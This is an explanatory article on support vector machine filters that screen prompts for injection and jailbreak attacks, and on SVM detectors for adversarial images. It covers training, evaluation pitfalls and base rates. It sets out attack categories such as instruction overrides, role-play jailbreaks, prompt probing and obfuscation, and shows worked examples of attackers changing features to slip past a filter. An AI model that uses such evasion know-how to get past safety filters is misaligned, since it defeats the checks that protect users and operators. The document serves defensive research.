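# Support vector machines as detectors of adversarial inputs

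## What an SVM detector is, why people use one, and what an attacker can change

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to classes that overlap and tested it on optical character recognition. Security engineers have since used SVMs against spam, malware and network intrusions, and more recently against *prompt injection*, which is text written to override the instructions given to a language model. In each of these security uses, the SVM is a *detector* that flags an input as an attack or passes it as benign. Unlike character recognition, these uses involve attackers who want the classifier to be wrong and can change what they send.

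Much of the theory of this problem comes from spam filtering. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the problem as a game between a classifier and a spammer who is penalized for every change to a message. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the classifier perfectly and studied how much a spammer could learn about it by sending queries.

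### A linear SVM on seven messages

Suppose a company runs an assistant built on a language model and puts an SVM filter in front of it. The filter sends the messages it flags to a slower check and passes the rest to the assistant. An SVM takes numbers as input, so the filter first turns each message into a list of numbers called *features*. Real filters use thousands of features, but this example uses two. The first, $x_1$, is the number of phrases telling the model to disregard its instructions, and the second, $x_2$, is the number of lines imitating the assistant's system formatting.

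A linear SVM gives the message a score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant offset. The filter flags the message when the score is above a threshold, which is zero unless the owner moves it. The *boundary* is the set of inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold: a straight line with two features, a flat hyperplane with more.

Training sets $w$ and $b$ using labelled examples, with label $y = +1$ for an attack and $y = -1$ for a benign message. The seven messages below are an example. Message 7 is a security newsletter that quotes an attack in full.

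| Message | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | Score | Label × score | Hinge loss | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, benign | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, benign | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3, benign | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4, attack | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5, attack | 3 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6, attack | 4 | 4 | +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, newsletter | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

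The scores come from $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1.5$, so the boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. An example's *margin* is its label times its score, which is positive when the filter classifies it correctly and larger the further it lies on the correct side. *Margin* also means the gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples, which is $1/\lVert w \rVert$ on each side, or about 1.41 here. SVM training keeps the weights small to widen this gap.

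No straight line gets all seven messages right, because the newsletter lies inside the triangle that the three attacks form. One might then ask for the line with the fewest mistakes, but Cortes and Vapnik point out that this problem is NP-complete in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. They add up the sizes of the violations instead of counting them. In the usual modern form the objective is

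$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The term inside the sum is the *hinge loss*. It is zero for an example with a margin of at least 1 and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin, so the newsletter, with a margin of −1.5, has a loss of 2.5. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) writes the same objective with a slack variable for each example in place of the hinge loss.

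The constant $C$ is the price of a violation relative to the width of the gap. The table uses $C = 1$. With $C = 0.1$ violations are cheap, and the solution moves to $w = (2/7, 2/7)$ and $b = -9/7$. The gap grows from 1.41 to 2.47 on each side, and the boundary shifts to $x_1 + x_2 = 4.5$, right up against attacks 4 and 5. The filter still gets every message right except the newsletter. (Anyone who reproduces this should check which loss the software uses. LinearSVC, the fast linear version in the Python library scikit-learn, uses the squared hinge loss, which gives a somewhat different line.)

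The last column explains the name of the method. The trained weights are always a weighted sum of the training examples,

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C,$$

and $\alpha_i$ is zero for every example that lies beyond the gap on its correct side. Messages 1 and 6 could vanish from the training set without moving the boundary at all. The examples with a non-zero $\alpha$ are the *support vectors*. An example that violates the gap, like the newsletter, gets the full $\alpha = C$.

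### Curved boundaries, and training without attacks

Substituting that sum into the score turns $w \cdot x$ into a sum of dot products $x_i \cdot x$, and a dot product is a crude measure of similarity. A *kernel* is a function $k$ that takes its place:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b.$$

Each support vector moves the score towards its own label, in proportion to $\alpha_i$ and to its similarity to the new message. The similarity function must equal a dot product in some other, usually much larger, feature space, and the SVM is linear in that space. The software never has to compute a message's coordinates there. Cortes and Vapnik mention polynomial boundaries whose feature space would have a billion dimensions.

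The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(u, v) = \exp\bigl(-\gamma \lVert u - v \rVert^2\bigr),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast. Attack 4 lies at distance 1 from the newsletter, so their similarity is 0.37 with $\gamma = 1$ and below 0.01 with $\gamma = 5$. With a large $\gamma$ and a large $C$ the SVM can carve a small benign pocket around the newsletter and get all seven messages right. Whether that is an improvement is another matter, since any attack that lands in the pocket now passes. Far from all the support vectors every similarity is close to zero and only $b$ is left, so the filter treats all sufficiently strange messages alike, whichever way $b$ happens to point.

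An owner who has plenty of ordinary traffic but no attacks to train on can use the *one-class SVM*, described by Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (2000). It needs only unlabelled examples, which it maps into the kernel's feature space and separates from the origin there with the widest possible gap. The score is $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x) - \rho$, where $\rho$ is a learned offset. A positive score means that the message looks like the training data and a negative score means that it looks new, which reverses the filter's sign convention. A parameter $\nu$ between 0 and 1 replaces $C$. It is an upper bound on the share of training examples left outside the region and a lower bound on the share that become support vectors. In one of the paper's toy runs, with $\nu = 0.1$, the shares were 3% and 24%. The owner can therefore use $\nu$ to limit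 false alarms directly, at least on the training data. The detector treats whatever is new as hostile, but Biggio and colleagues observe that harmless network traffic can look anomalous too, and that accurate anomaly detectors often have high false-alarm rates for this reason.

### Why people choose an SVM

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, makes the most explicit case for putting an SVM, a method from 1995, in front of a language model. Corll argues that the first filter should be fast, static and easy to inspect because it runs on every request, and that it should not be another model that could follow instructions in the incoming text.

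A linear SVM is distinctive because the text it classifies can't give it instructions. A language model used as a detector reads the attack as text, which can contain instructions. Corll calls such a detector *promptable*, since the content it classifies can alter its behaviour. A linear SVM only multiplies and adds numbers, so it can't follow an instruction to skip a feature. The sender still controls the features by choosing the text, so the ordinary ways of fooling a detector remain available. The protection also covers only the SVM itself. If the features come from a language model's internal state, the message can influence that model before the SVM receives any numbers.

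Training is *convex*, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best, and Cortes and Vapnik stress that the resulting decision function is unique. Two engineers with the same data, features and settings should get the same filter, which makes audits and comparisons much easier than with a neural network. That filter is the best solution to the objective above, but the objective doesn't account for an attacker.

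SVMs can also do well on little data. Corll, for example, trained on 5,000 samples. Some theory supports this. Cortes and Vapnik show that when a hyperplane separates the training data without errors, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of features does not appear in the bound, and on real problems they found ratios as low as 0.03. But the bound requires new examples to come from the same source as the training data. The classes in a small training set can also differ by accident, such as in length or language, and a linear SVM will use those differences.

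A linear SVM is fast because it scores each message with one dot product. Corll measured an average of well under a millisecond per message, against a median of 49 milliseconds for a small neural detector. A kernel SVM is slower because it has to compare each message with every support vector. Training time for scikit-learn's kernel SVM also grows at least quadratically with the number of samples and may become impractical beyond tens of thousands, according to documentation hosted by OpenML.

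Inspectable feature weights are also limited to linear SVMs. With a Gaussian kernel, an engineer has only support vectors to inspect. In the linear case, the engineer can list the features with the largest weights and notice, for example, that the filter reacts to the word "password" rather than to attempts to take control. The list does not show whether an attacker could do without those features, and an attacker who obtains it learns which features to change.

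The wide gap is the method's main attraction, but also the one most likely to mislead, because it is measured on the training examples. The usual argument that a wide gap helps with new inputs assumes what Biggio and colleagues call *stationarity*, meaning that training data and operational data come from the same distribution. An attacker who edits messages breaks that assumption. In the seven-message example, lowering $C$ from 1 to 0.1 made the gap three quarters wider but made the filter easier to evade. To get attacks 4 and 5 past the filter, their sender has to remove two of the counted items when $C = 1$, but only one when $C = 0.1$. A wide gap on training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter will resist manipulated inputs, and at low $C$ it may not even be evidence that it will.

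The units matter as well. Doubling the scale of a feature stretches the gap along that feature and costs the attacker nothing extra.

### Evasion, poisoning and strategic adaptation

An attacker can change the input or the detector. In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the detector alone and changes an input at test time so that the detector lets it through. The usual example, which Biggio and colleagues use, is a spammer writing "che4p" for "cheap".

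The owner then adds the new spam to the training set and retrains the filter, so that "che4p" also becomes a suspicious word. Most filters stay useful by repeating this cycle, but it also lets attackers influence training, because the training set now contains messages they wrote. *Poisoning* is changing the training data so that the learned boundary moves. The poisoned messages don't need to achieve anything when they arrive, because their effect comes after the next retraining, possibly on quite different messages.

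In *strategic adaptation*, people change their features to get a better decision from a filter. A *strategic user* does this only when the better decision is worth the cost. Dalvi and colleagues model a spammer who alters a message when the total cost of the changes is smaller than the gain from getting it through, and otherwise leaves it alone. Such a spammer would not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Suppose that removing one counted item costs 1 and that passing is worth 3. With the boundary at $x_1 + x_2 = 3$, the senders of attacks 4 and 5 can get through at a cost of 2, so they change their messages. The sender of attack 6 would need changes costing 5, so that message stays as it is.

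Strategic users are not always hostile. For example, a customer who gets flagged for writing "ignore my previous instructions about the delivery address" will rephrase. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, only malicious users change their messages, a simplification that a filter's owner may not want to keep.

Adversarial change differs from ordinary drift, in which language or traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the detector. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods for drifting data allow the source of the data to change over time, but not in ways that depend on the classifier. Attackers' inputs do depend on the classifier, because each new decision boundary gives attackers a new reason to change them.

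### Error measures and budgets

A detector can miss a malicious input or flag a benign one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two mistakes. Corll tested a linear SVM on 524 held-out messages, 248 malicious and 276 benign. It missed 10 of the malicious messages and flagged 31 of the benign ones.

- *Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 238 of 248, or 96.0%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks: 238 of 269, or 88.5%.
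- The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags: 31 of 276, or 11.2%.

The precision figure depends heavily on the test set being almost half attacks. Attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks. At the same recall and false-positive rate, the filter flags 96 attacks and about 11,200 benign messages, so precision drops below 1%. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) considers a first filter whose alarms go to a second check. It notes that benign traffic far outweighs attacks and that each false alarm requires one more check, which takes on the order of a second if a language model does it. At one second each, checking the false alarms among the 100,000 messages would take about three hours. The false-positive rate also varies with the kind of text. Corll measured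 51.9% on security texts that quote or discuss attacks.

Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. The score is not a probability, so it does not directly indicate where to set the threshold. According to scikit-learn's user guide *Support Vector Machines*, SVMs do not directly provide probability estimates, and the library needs an extra, computationally intensive round of cross-validation to calculate them.

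None of these figures describes a detector under attack. For that one needs a limit on what the attacker can do. Write $\delta$ for the change that an attacker makes to the features. A *norm* turns $\delta$ into a single size, and the *budget* is the largest size allowed. The common norms are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

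Choosing one of these norms means making a claim about what attackers find hard. Starting from attack 5 with the $C = 1$ filter, a sender can remove two override phrases, $\delta = (-2, 0)$, or one phrase and one fake system line, $\delta = (-1, -1)$. Either change lowers the score by 1, to the threshold. Both have size 2 in the $\ell_1$ norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the first has size 2 and the second has size 1, so a budget of 1 allows only the second. Lowd and Meek use a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, in which changes to some features count for more than changes to others. For example, a spammer loses more by deleting the product's name than by deleting most other words.

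A norm on features only approximates the limits on what an attacker can change. A paraphrase can alter hundreds of features and still serve the attacker's purpose, and some small changes to the features don't correspond to any message that a person could write.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the detector still classifies correctly after the worst change within the budget. For example, on six test messages with the same features as messages 1 to 6, the filters with $C = 1$ and $C = 0.1$ both have an ordinary accuracy of 100%. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 1, the robust accuracy is 100% for $C = 1$ but 67% for $C = 0.1$, because attacks 4 and 5 get through.

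Robust accuracy also depends on which messages can be changed. With $C = 1$ and a budget of 3, it is 67% if only the attacks can change. If the benign messages can change too, it is 33%, because the worst change also pushes messages 2 and 3 over the line. For perturbed images, it makes sense to count both kinds of mistake, since an attacker may want either. For a message filter, counting both means assuming that somebody will make harmless messages look like attacks. Attackers sometimes do this to swamp the second check, but an owner who does not expect it should report the two numbers separately.

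## Building a detector from the text of a prompt

Two recent projects use a linear SVM to screen prompts before they reach a language model, using only the prompt's text. Corll describes Mirror, the source of the 524-message test above, in a single-author preprint from March 2026 about Parapet, Corll's own layered open-source defence. Rao and colleagues published PromptScreen in December 2025 to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules. PromptScreen normalises the text, turns it into weighted word counts and passes these to a linear SVM inside a pipeline of several checks. Corll reports that PromptScreen performed well on an ordinary processor with a corpus of more than 30,000 prompts.

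*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea more widely, on 43,523 prompts from nine public sources. Two of the researchers had worked on PromptScreen. The study compared different kinds of model, whereas Corll kept the model simple and worked on the training data.

### Deciding what counts as an attack

The owner of a detector first has to define the positive class, because a linear SVM uses a single set of weights for the whole class. Corll limits the class to attempts to take control of the model, divided into eight categories: overriding instructions, role-play jailbreaks, probing for hidden instructions, extracting data, adversarial suffixes (strings added to a request to make the model comply), instructions hidden in outside documents, obfuscated text, and attempts to get round a stated restriction. Corll excludes toxic text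 and requests for bomb-making instructions. These may deserve a refusal, but they do not interfere with the model's instructions, and Corll leaves them to later checks.

Public datasets often fail to separate harmful requests from prompt injections. Of 167 examples that Corll removed after review, 34% were harmful requests labeled as prompt injections. In a separate evaluation, the SVM and a neural detector each caught only about 21% of reworded prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Corll read the prompts and found that they were plain harmful requests with no injection in them, so the result did not show a limit shared by both detectors, as it had first appeared to. Majhi and colleagues found the reverse problem with Llama Guard 3, a neural model that sorts text into 14 kinds of harmful content. It caught essentially none of their jailbreaks because none of its categories covers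 hijacking a model.

Training a detector on a narrow class of attacks may also reduce false alarms. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with injections that make a model leak data through its tools, recommends training a classifier on that one task to keep the false-positive rate low. The recommendation is inferred from how general classifiers behave, since the project had not fine-tuned one for the task.

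### Turning the text into features

The usual starting point is to count words and correct for how ordinary each word is. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word $t$ in a prompt $d$ the value

$$\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\cdot \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)},$$

where $\mathrm{tf}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the prompt, $N$ is the number of training prompts and $\mathrm{df}$ is the number of training prompts that contain the word. Software libraries add small corrections. With 10,000 training prompts, a word found in 10 of them counts 6.9 per occurrence, and a word found in half of them counts 0.69.

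The vocabulary is limited to words that occurred in the training prompts. Any other word has no weight, so it does not affect the SVM's score. If an attack consists mostly of such words, its score depends on the offset $b$ and the few words that are in the vocabulary.

*Character n-grams* are runs of $n$ consecutive characters. Mirror uses runs of 3 to 5 characters and records only whether each one is present. It drops runs that occur in fewer than five training messages and keeps at most 15,000. The word "ignore", with a space on each side, contains 15 such runs. "Ignored" shares 12 of them and the misspelling "ignor" shares 9, while a word-based SVM treats all three as unrelated. In Corll's early experiments, word features did well on role-play and instruction overrides, but character features picked up adversarial suffixes, obfuscation and indirect injection that word features missed.

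The detector in the headline test uses scikit-learn's word-boundary setting, which splits the text into words and takes n-grams only within each word. Its features can show that a message contains pieces of "ignore", "previous" and "instructions", but not that they form a phrase. Corll also argues that a character window can recognize words with spaces between their letters because it slides over word boundaries, but no feature in this detector spans two words.

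The choice of text features hardly matters on familiar data. Majhi and colleagues measured their SVM by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The SVM scored 0.964 with words and word pairs, 0.959 with character n-grams and 0.964 with both together.

A dense *embedding* is a different kind of feature. It is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, computed three kinds of embedding for 467,057 prompts, 24% of them malicious. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found no clear boundary between attacks and benign prompts. They also trained classifiers and measured the *AUC*, the probability that a random attack scores higher than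 a random benign prompt (0.5 is chance). Logistic regression, which is linear like the SVM here, reached 0.61 to 0.64. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.73 to 0.76.

Corll started from this result and asked whether linear classifiers fail on the task itself or only on this representation of it. The plots can't settle that, because the linear projection among them kept about a quarter of the variation in the data, and points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full space. The logistic regression is better evidence, although Ayub and Majumdar didn't train an SVM. But one dataset supplied 97% of their prompts before they removed duplicates, so the low scores may reflect that dataset's labels as much as the embeddings. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, reached an AUC of 0.996 with logistic regression on another dense representation, the internal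 state of a language model. Dense features therefore don't rule out a linear boundary in general, though Fomin's figure dropped under a stricter test.

### Matching attacks with benign text

If every attack in the training set is a short command and every benign example is a long email, a linear SVM can classify every example correctly by learning the vocabulary of emails. Researchers call this a *shortcut*. Corll's loosely organised early models, for example, relied on fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential".

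Corll's remedy, Mirror, divides the training data into cells. Each cell holds attacks of one category in one language, along with benign messages of similar topic, format and length. If both classes contain long and short messages on the same subjects, neither length nor subject separates them. Eight categories and four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic) make 32 cells. The first attempt filled 18 of them, and the final attempt filled 31. The remaining cell, for Russian-language attacks that try to get around restrictions, has no attacks because a review of the available sources found only two doubtful candidates.

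The corpus has 5,000 samples because Corll could not find more public data that met the rules, and Corll does not claim that performance had levelled off at that size. The cells are very uneven in size. An English cell typically holds 234 attacks and 199 benign messages, while an Arabic cell typically holds 22 attacks and 19 benign messages. About three quarters of the examples in the cells are English. Even where an Arabic cell is filled, 22 attacks are very few to learn a category from.

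Corll tested whether matching helps by training on five mixtures of matched and unmatched data from an earlier version of the corpus, with three random seeds for each mixture.

| Share of matched data | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.837 |
| 70% | 0.825 |
| 50% | 0.819 |
| 30% | 0.819 |
| 0% | 0.788 |

Corll concludes that no blend beats fully matched data. The table shows that the first 30% brings 0.031 of the total 0.049 gain, which is useful to know for an owner with little time to curate data.

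The next version used a corpus with more strictly controlled sources and the same kind of model. F1 rose from 0.835 to 0.918, and to 0.926 after more cleaning. False positives fell from 356 to 62 and then to 50, while recall fell from 93% to 91%. Corll takes this as the clearest evidence for the method. I trust the ablation more, because here the test set changed along with the training data. It shrank from 2,386 messages to 1,875, and some of the improvement may come from an easier or cleaner test.

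Neural detectors learn shortcuts too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five of them on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 53.9% of these prompts, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless ones, and Lakera's flagged 58.5%, compared with 9.1%. The two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger words, so Li and colleagues removed those words and tested again. The rates fell to 23.8% for ProtectAI and 47.7% for Lakera. The words therefore explain most of ProtectAI's extra false alarms but only about a fifth of Lakera's.

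Li and colleagues did not test an SVM, but an SVM trained on word or character counts has little to use except such surface patterns. They suggest adding benign examples that look like attacks, but leave open how this would affect the detection of real attacks. Corll's ablation is some evidence that adding them helps overall. By contrast, Majhi and colleagues gave their SVMs eight extra features, including the prompt's length and its share of capital letters. If attacks in the training data happen to be longer, such a detector can use length directly as a shortcut.

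Matching can't solve every problem. For example, a newsletter that quotes an attack contains all of the attack's n-grams, so a detector without access to context can tell the two apart only by the surrounding text.

### Keeping the test data separate

Corll found that 18.6% of the test messages for the unmatched baseline were also in its training data, compared with 7% for an early matched corpus. Left uncorrected, the baseline's overlap would have made it look far better than it was, because it had memorised the answers for those messages. Corll now sets the test messages aside before any training and compares content hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, before every run. This catches copies, but not different attacks written from the same template.

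Fomin measured how much difference that can make, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Many of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right up to 96.6% of the time. With a random split, the AUC was 0.996, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it. Among six datasets with official test sets, the loss of accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the samples and balancing the classes, did not close the gap.

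These detectors use a model's internal state rather than text, but Majhi and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They trained on four sources and tested on five others, and the recall of the word-based SVM fell from 95% to 27%. Part of that fall may come from a change in what counts as an attack. The five new sources include AdvBench, which Fomin classes as direct harmful requests, and a set from JailbreakBench, in which Corll found the same kind of material. An SVM that has learned jailbreak templates would not necessarily flag a plain question about weapons.

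An owner with several data sources can also check individual weights. Fomin trains the classifier once on everything and once without each dataset $i$, and calculates for each feature $j$

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$. A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. If the weight of a fragment of "password" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, $r_j$ is 0.125, and the fragment probably identifies that dataset. Fomin classed 28% to 44% of the most important features as shortcuts by this measure. Nothing in the formula depends on the kind of feature, so it works for the n-gram weights of a linear SVM as well. The datasets do have to be independent. Fomin merged two of them, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both use the same system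 prompts about protecting a password.

### How the trained detectors compare

Corll trained the final SVM with $C = 1$ and no class weights, and reports an F1 of 92.07% on the 524 messages, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.5% to 94.3%. Corll also ran Prompt Guard 2, a neural detector from Meta with 22 million parameters, on the same messages. Its precision was 88.7%, about the same as the SVM's, but it missed 138 of the 248 attacks. Its recall was therefore 44.35%, compared with 95.97% for the SVM, and its F1 was 59.14%.

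The comparison favours the SVM because it had trained on the same languages and attack categories as the test, while Prompt Guard 2 was used as released, with its default threshold. The SVM's result is also the best from a search over settings, and Corll describes no separate validation set for choosing among them, so some of its lead may be due to chance in the test messages. Corll did not test attacks reworded to remove telltale phrases but keep their meaning, and calls them an open problem for any sparse linear model.

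Majhi and colleagues made the fairer comparison because they fine-tuned the neural models on jailbreak data too. DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2-2B are *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. Mamba-130M is a small network of another type, which reads text in sequence.

| Detector | F1, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | F1, obfuscated text | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
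| SVM, words | 0.964 | 27.0% | 0.910 | 3.4 ms |
| SVM, characters | 0.959 | 24.1% | 0.933 | 4.6 ms |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 47.9% | 0.684 | 27.5 ms |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 66.5% | 0.687 | 48.5 ms |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 97.5% | 0.927 | 24.3 ms |

On prompts from familiar sources, the SVM no longer has a large lead over a neural detector, and Gemma scores one point higher. The SVM is still much cheaper, at an estimated $0.17 per million prompts against $13.54 for Gemma. On prompts from new sources, both transformers clearly beat the SVMs.

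The other results are harder to interpret. The test set for new sources has 3,196 attacks and only 100 benign prompts, so a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.985. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 benign prompts. A single version of Mamba also produced all three of its results, and its training included the general jailbreak data, so it had probably seen the supposedly new sources. Such exposure can greatly raise a score. In an appendix, LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, scores 0.991 on the new sources, against 0.412 in the main results, probably because the appendix version had trained on a mixture of all nine sources.

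The results on obfuscated text, which has digits in place of letters, random misspellings and invisible characters, raise the same doubt. LightGBM scores 0.948 on it in the main results but 0.35 in the appendix. The two scores would be consistent if the classifiers in the main results had trained on obfuscated text and those in the appendix had not. In that case, the SVMs' lead over the transformers on this text would be due more to the training data than to the SVMs themselves.

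### Setting the threshold when attacks are rare

In the seven-message example, the newsletter scores 1.5, so raising the threshold from 0 to 2 lets it through. But attacks 4 and 5 score 1, so they also get through, and the filter catches only attack 6.

Corll faced this choice on a large scale with the security texts mentioned earlier, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking contests. Raising the threshold from 0 to +2 cut the SVM's false-positive rate on them from 51.9% to 12.3%, but Corll does not report how many attacks it would then miss. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%, which is better than the SVM at its normal threshold but, in Corll's view, still far too high for production. (Corll gives the size of this set as 2,386 documents, the same number as in an earlier general test set, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

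For ordinary traffic, the number of false alarms per true one is

$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of messages that are attacks. With Mirror's false-positive rate of 31/276, its recall of 238/248 and one attack per 1,000 requests, this gives about 117. To get down to one false alarm per true one at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%. A test with 276 benign messages can't confirm such a rate. Even with no false alarms at all, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%. It would take roughly 3,100 benign messages without a single false alarm to support the claim with 95% confidence.

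A threshold chosen for the best F1 on a balanced test set may therefore work poorly when attacks are rare. Majhi and colleagues chose LightGBM's threshold that way, on data with 55% attacks, and got 0.33 rather than the usual 0.5. With rare attacks, the same method would normally give a much higher threshold. Calibrated probabilities also depend on the share of attacks in the data. If attacks make up 55% of the calibration data, a message given a 90% probability of being an attack would have a probability of only about 0.7% in traffic with one attack per 1,000 messages.

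A more practical way to set the threshold is to start from how much traffic the second check can handle. If it can handle 1%, the owner sets the threshold at the score that 1% of recent messages exceed, then measures recall at that threshold. If recall is too low, the owner needs better features or a faster second check.

The base-rate problem also affects the second check. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages with 100 attacks, Mirror flags roughly 11,300 messages. Suppose Prompt Guard 2 checks these with the error rates from Corll's test, and its mistakes are unrelated to Mirror's. About 570 false alarms remain, or 13 for every true one, and only 43 of the 100 attacks are still flagged. Requiring a second check to confirm every alarm can remove false positives, but it can only lower recall.

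Majhi and colleagues arrange their pipeline, GuardChain, differently. It applies fixed patterns first, then LightGBM or an SVM. Mamba runs only if the second stage gives a probability within 0.15 of one half, which happens for just 1.9% of prompts from familiar sources. This saves money, but later stages can't correct a decision an earlier stage has made. Adding the pattern stage in front of LightGBM lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909.

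LightGBM and the patterns together missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks from new sources. Mamba received and caught 397 of these, and the remaining 1,910, or 60% of all the attacks, got through the pipeline. Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes that bypassed Mamba, although the 397 did not bypass it. Widening the band of uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.15 had already raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573. Majhi and colleagues suggest widening it further where unfamiliar attacks are common, or sending prompts to Mamba before accepting a confident prediction from LightGBM.

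## Building a detector from a neural network's internal signals

Mirror and PromptScreen read only the text of a prompt. An SVM can also take its features from the neural network that it protects. A network processes an input in layers, and the numbers that each layer produces are its *activations*. The last layer gives a raw score, or *logit*, to every possible answer. For an image classifier the answers are classes such as "goldfish". For a language model they are *tokens*, the words and word fragments that could come next. The *softmax* function turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_n$ into probabilities:

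$$p_j = \frac{e^{l_j}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}.$$

Researchers first tried such detectors on *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is often highly confident in that answer, but its logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities, can still be unusual. Li and Li, in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, counted how many classes received a logit above 20 from a classifier of photographs. The average was about one class for a normal image and 0.01 for an adversarial one. This difference can disappear in the softmax probabilities because they depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, logits of 22 and 15 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.91%, and logits of 12 and 3 give it 99.99%. An SVM that receives the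 logits themselves can tell the two cases apart.

Unlike text detectors, these detectors require access to the network's internal signals, and the network has to process the input before the SVM can classify it.

### Detectors for adversarial images

In 2017, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, in *SafetyNet*, attached a Gaussian-kernel SVM to a late layer of an image classifier. They first replaced each activation with 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold (another version used four levels). The squared distance between two such codes is the number of units in which they differ, $d$, so the kernel becomes

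$$k(c, c') = \exp\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, two codes that differ in 2 units have a similarity of 0.37, and two that differ in 20 units have a similarity below 0.0001. The SVM works much like a matcher that compares the input's code with stored codes. The coarse codes discard small differences, and Lu and colleagues believe this is why their detector handled attacks missing from its training data better than a neural detector did. The codes also make an attacker's search harder, because most tiny changes to an image don't alter its code, so the score doesn't show which change would help.

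Lu and colleagues applied this to a system that judges whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. The SVM flagged 81% to 89% of the adversarial pairs, but also 12% to 17% of the unaltered ones. They also tested an adaptive attack, which used a smoother approximation of the detector to try to fool the classifier and the SVM together. Without an attack, 9.7% of the fakes passed as real. An attack on the classifier alone raised this to 9.9%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 16.3%. Without the SVM, the same adaptive attack got 32.8% of the fakes past the classifier.

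The results for the reverse goal, making real scenes look fake, suggest that the adaptive search was weak. The attack on the classifier alone succeeded in 5.0% of cases and the adaptive attack in 3.7%. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the attack that ignores it, so a thorough search should never do worse. The 16.3% is therefore better treated as a minimum for the detector's true failure rate.

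Li and Li, also in 2017, looked at earlier layers. An image classifier's convolutional layers apply many small filters across the whole image, and each filter produces a map of values. Li and Li treated each map as a sample of numbers and summarised it by its minimum, maximum, quartiles and a measure of how far it departs from normal images. They fed these statistics to a cascade of SVMs, one per layer. Each SVM clears the images that look clearly normal and hands the rest to the next one, so an image counts as adversarial only if every SVM finds it suspicious. If stage $i$ keeps a share $t_i$ of the adversarial images that reach it, the cascade detects

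$$T = \prod_i t_i.$$
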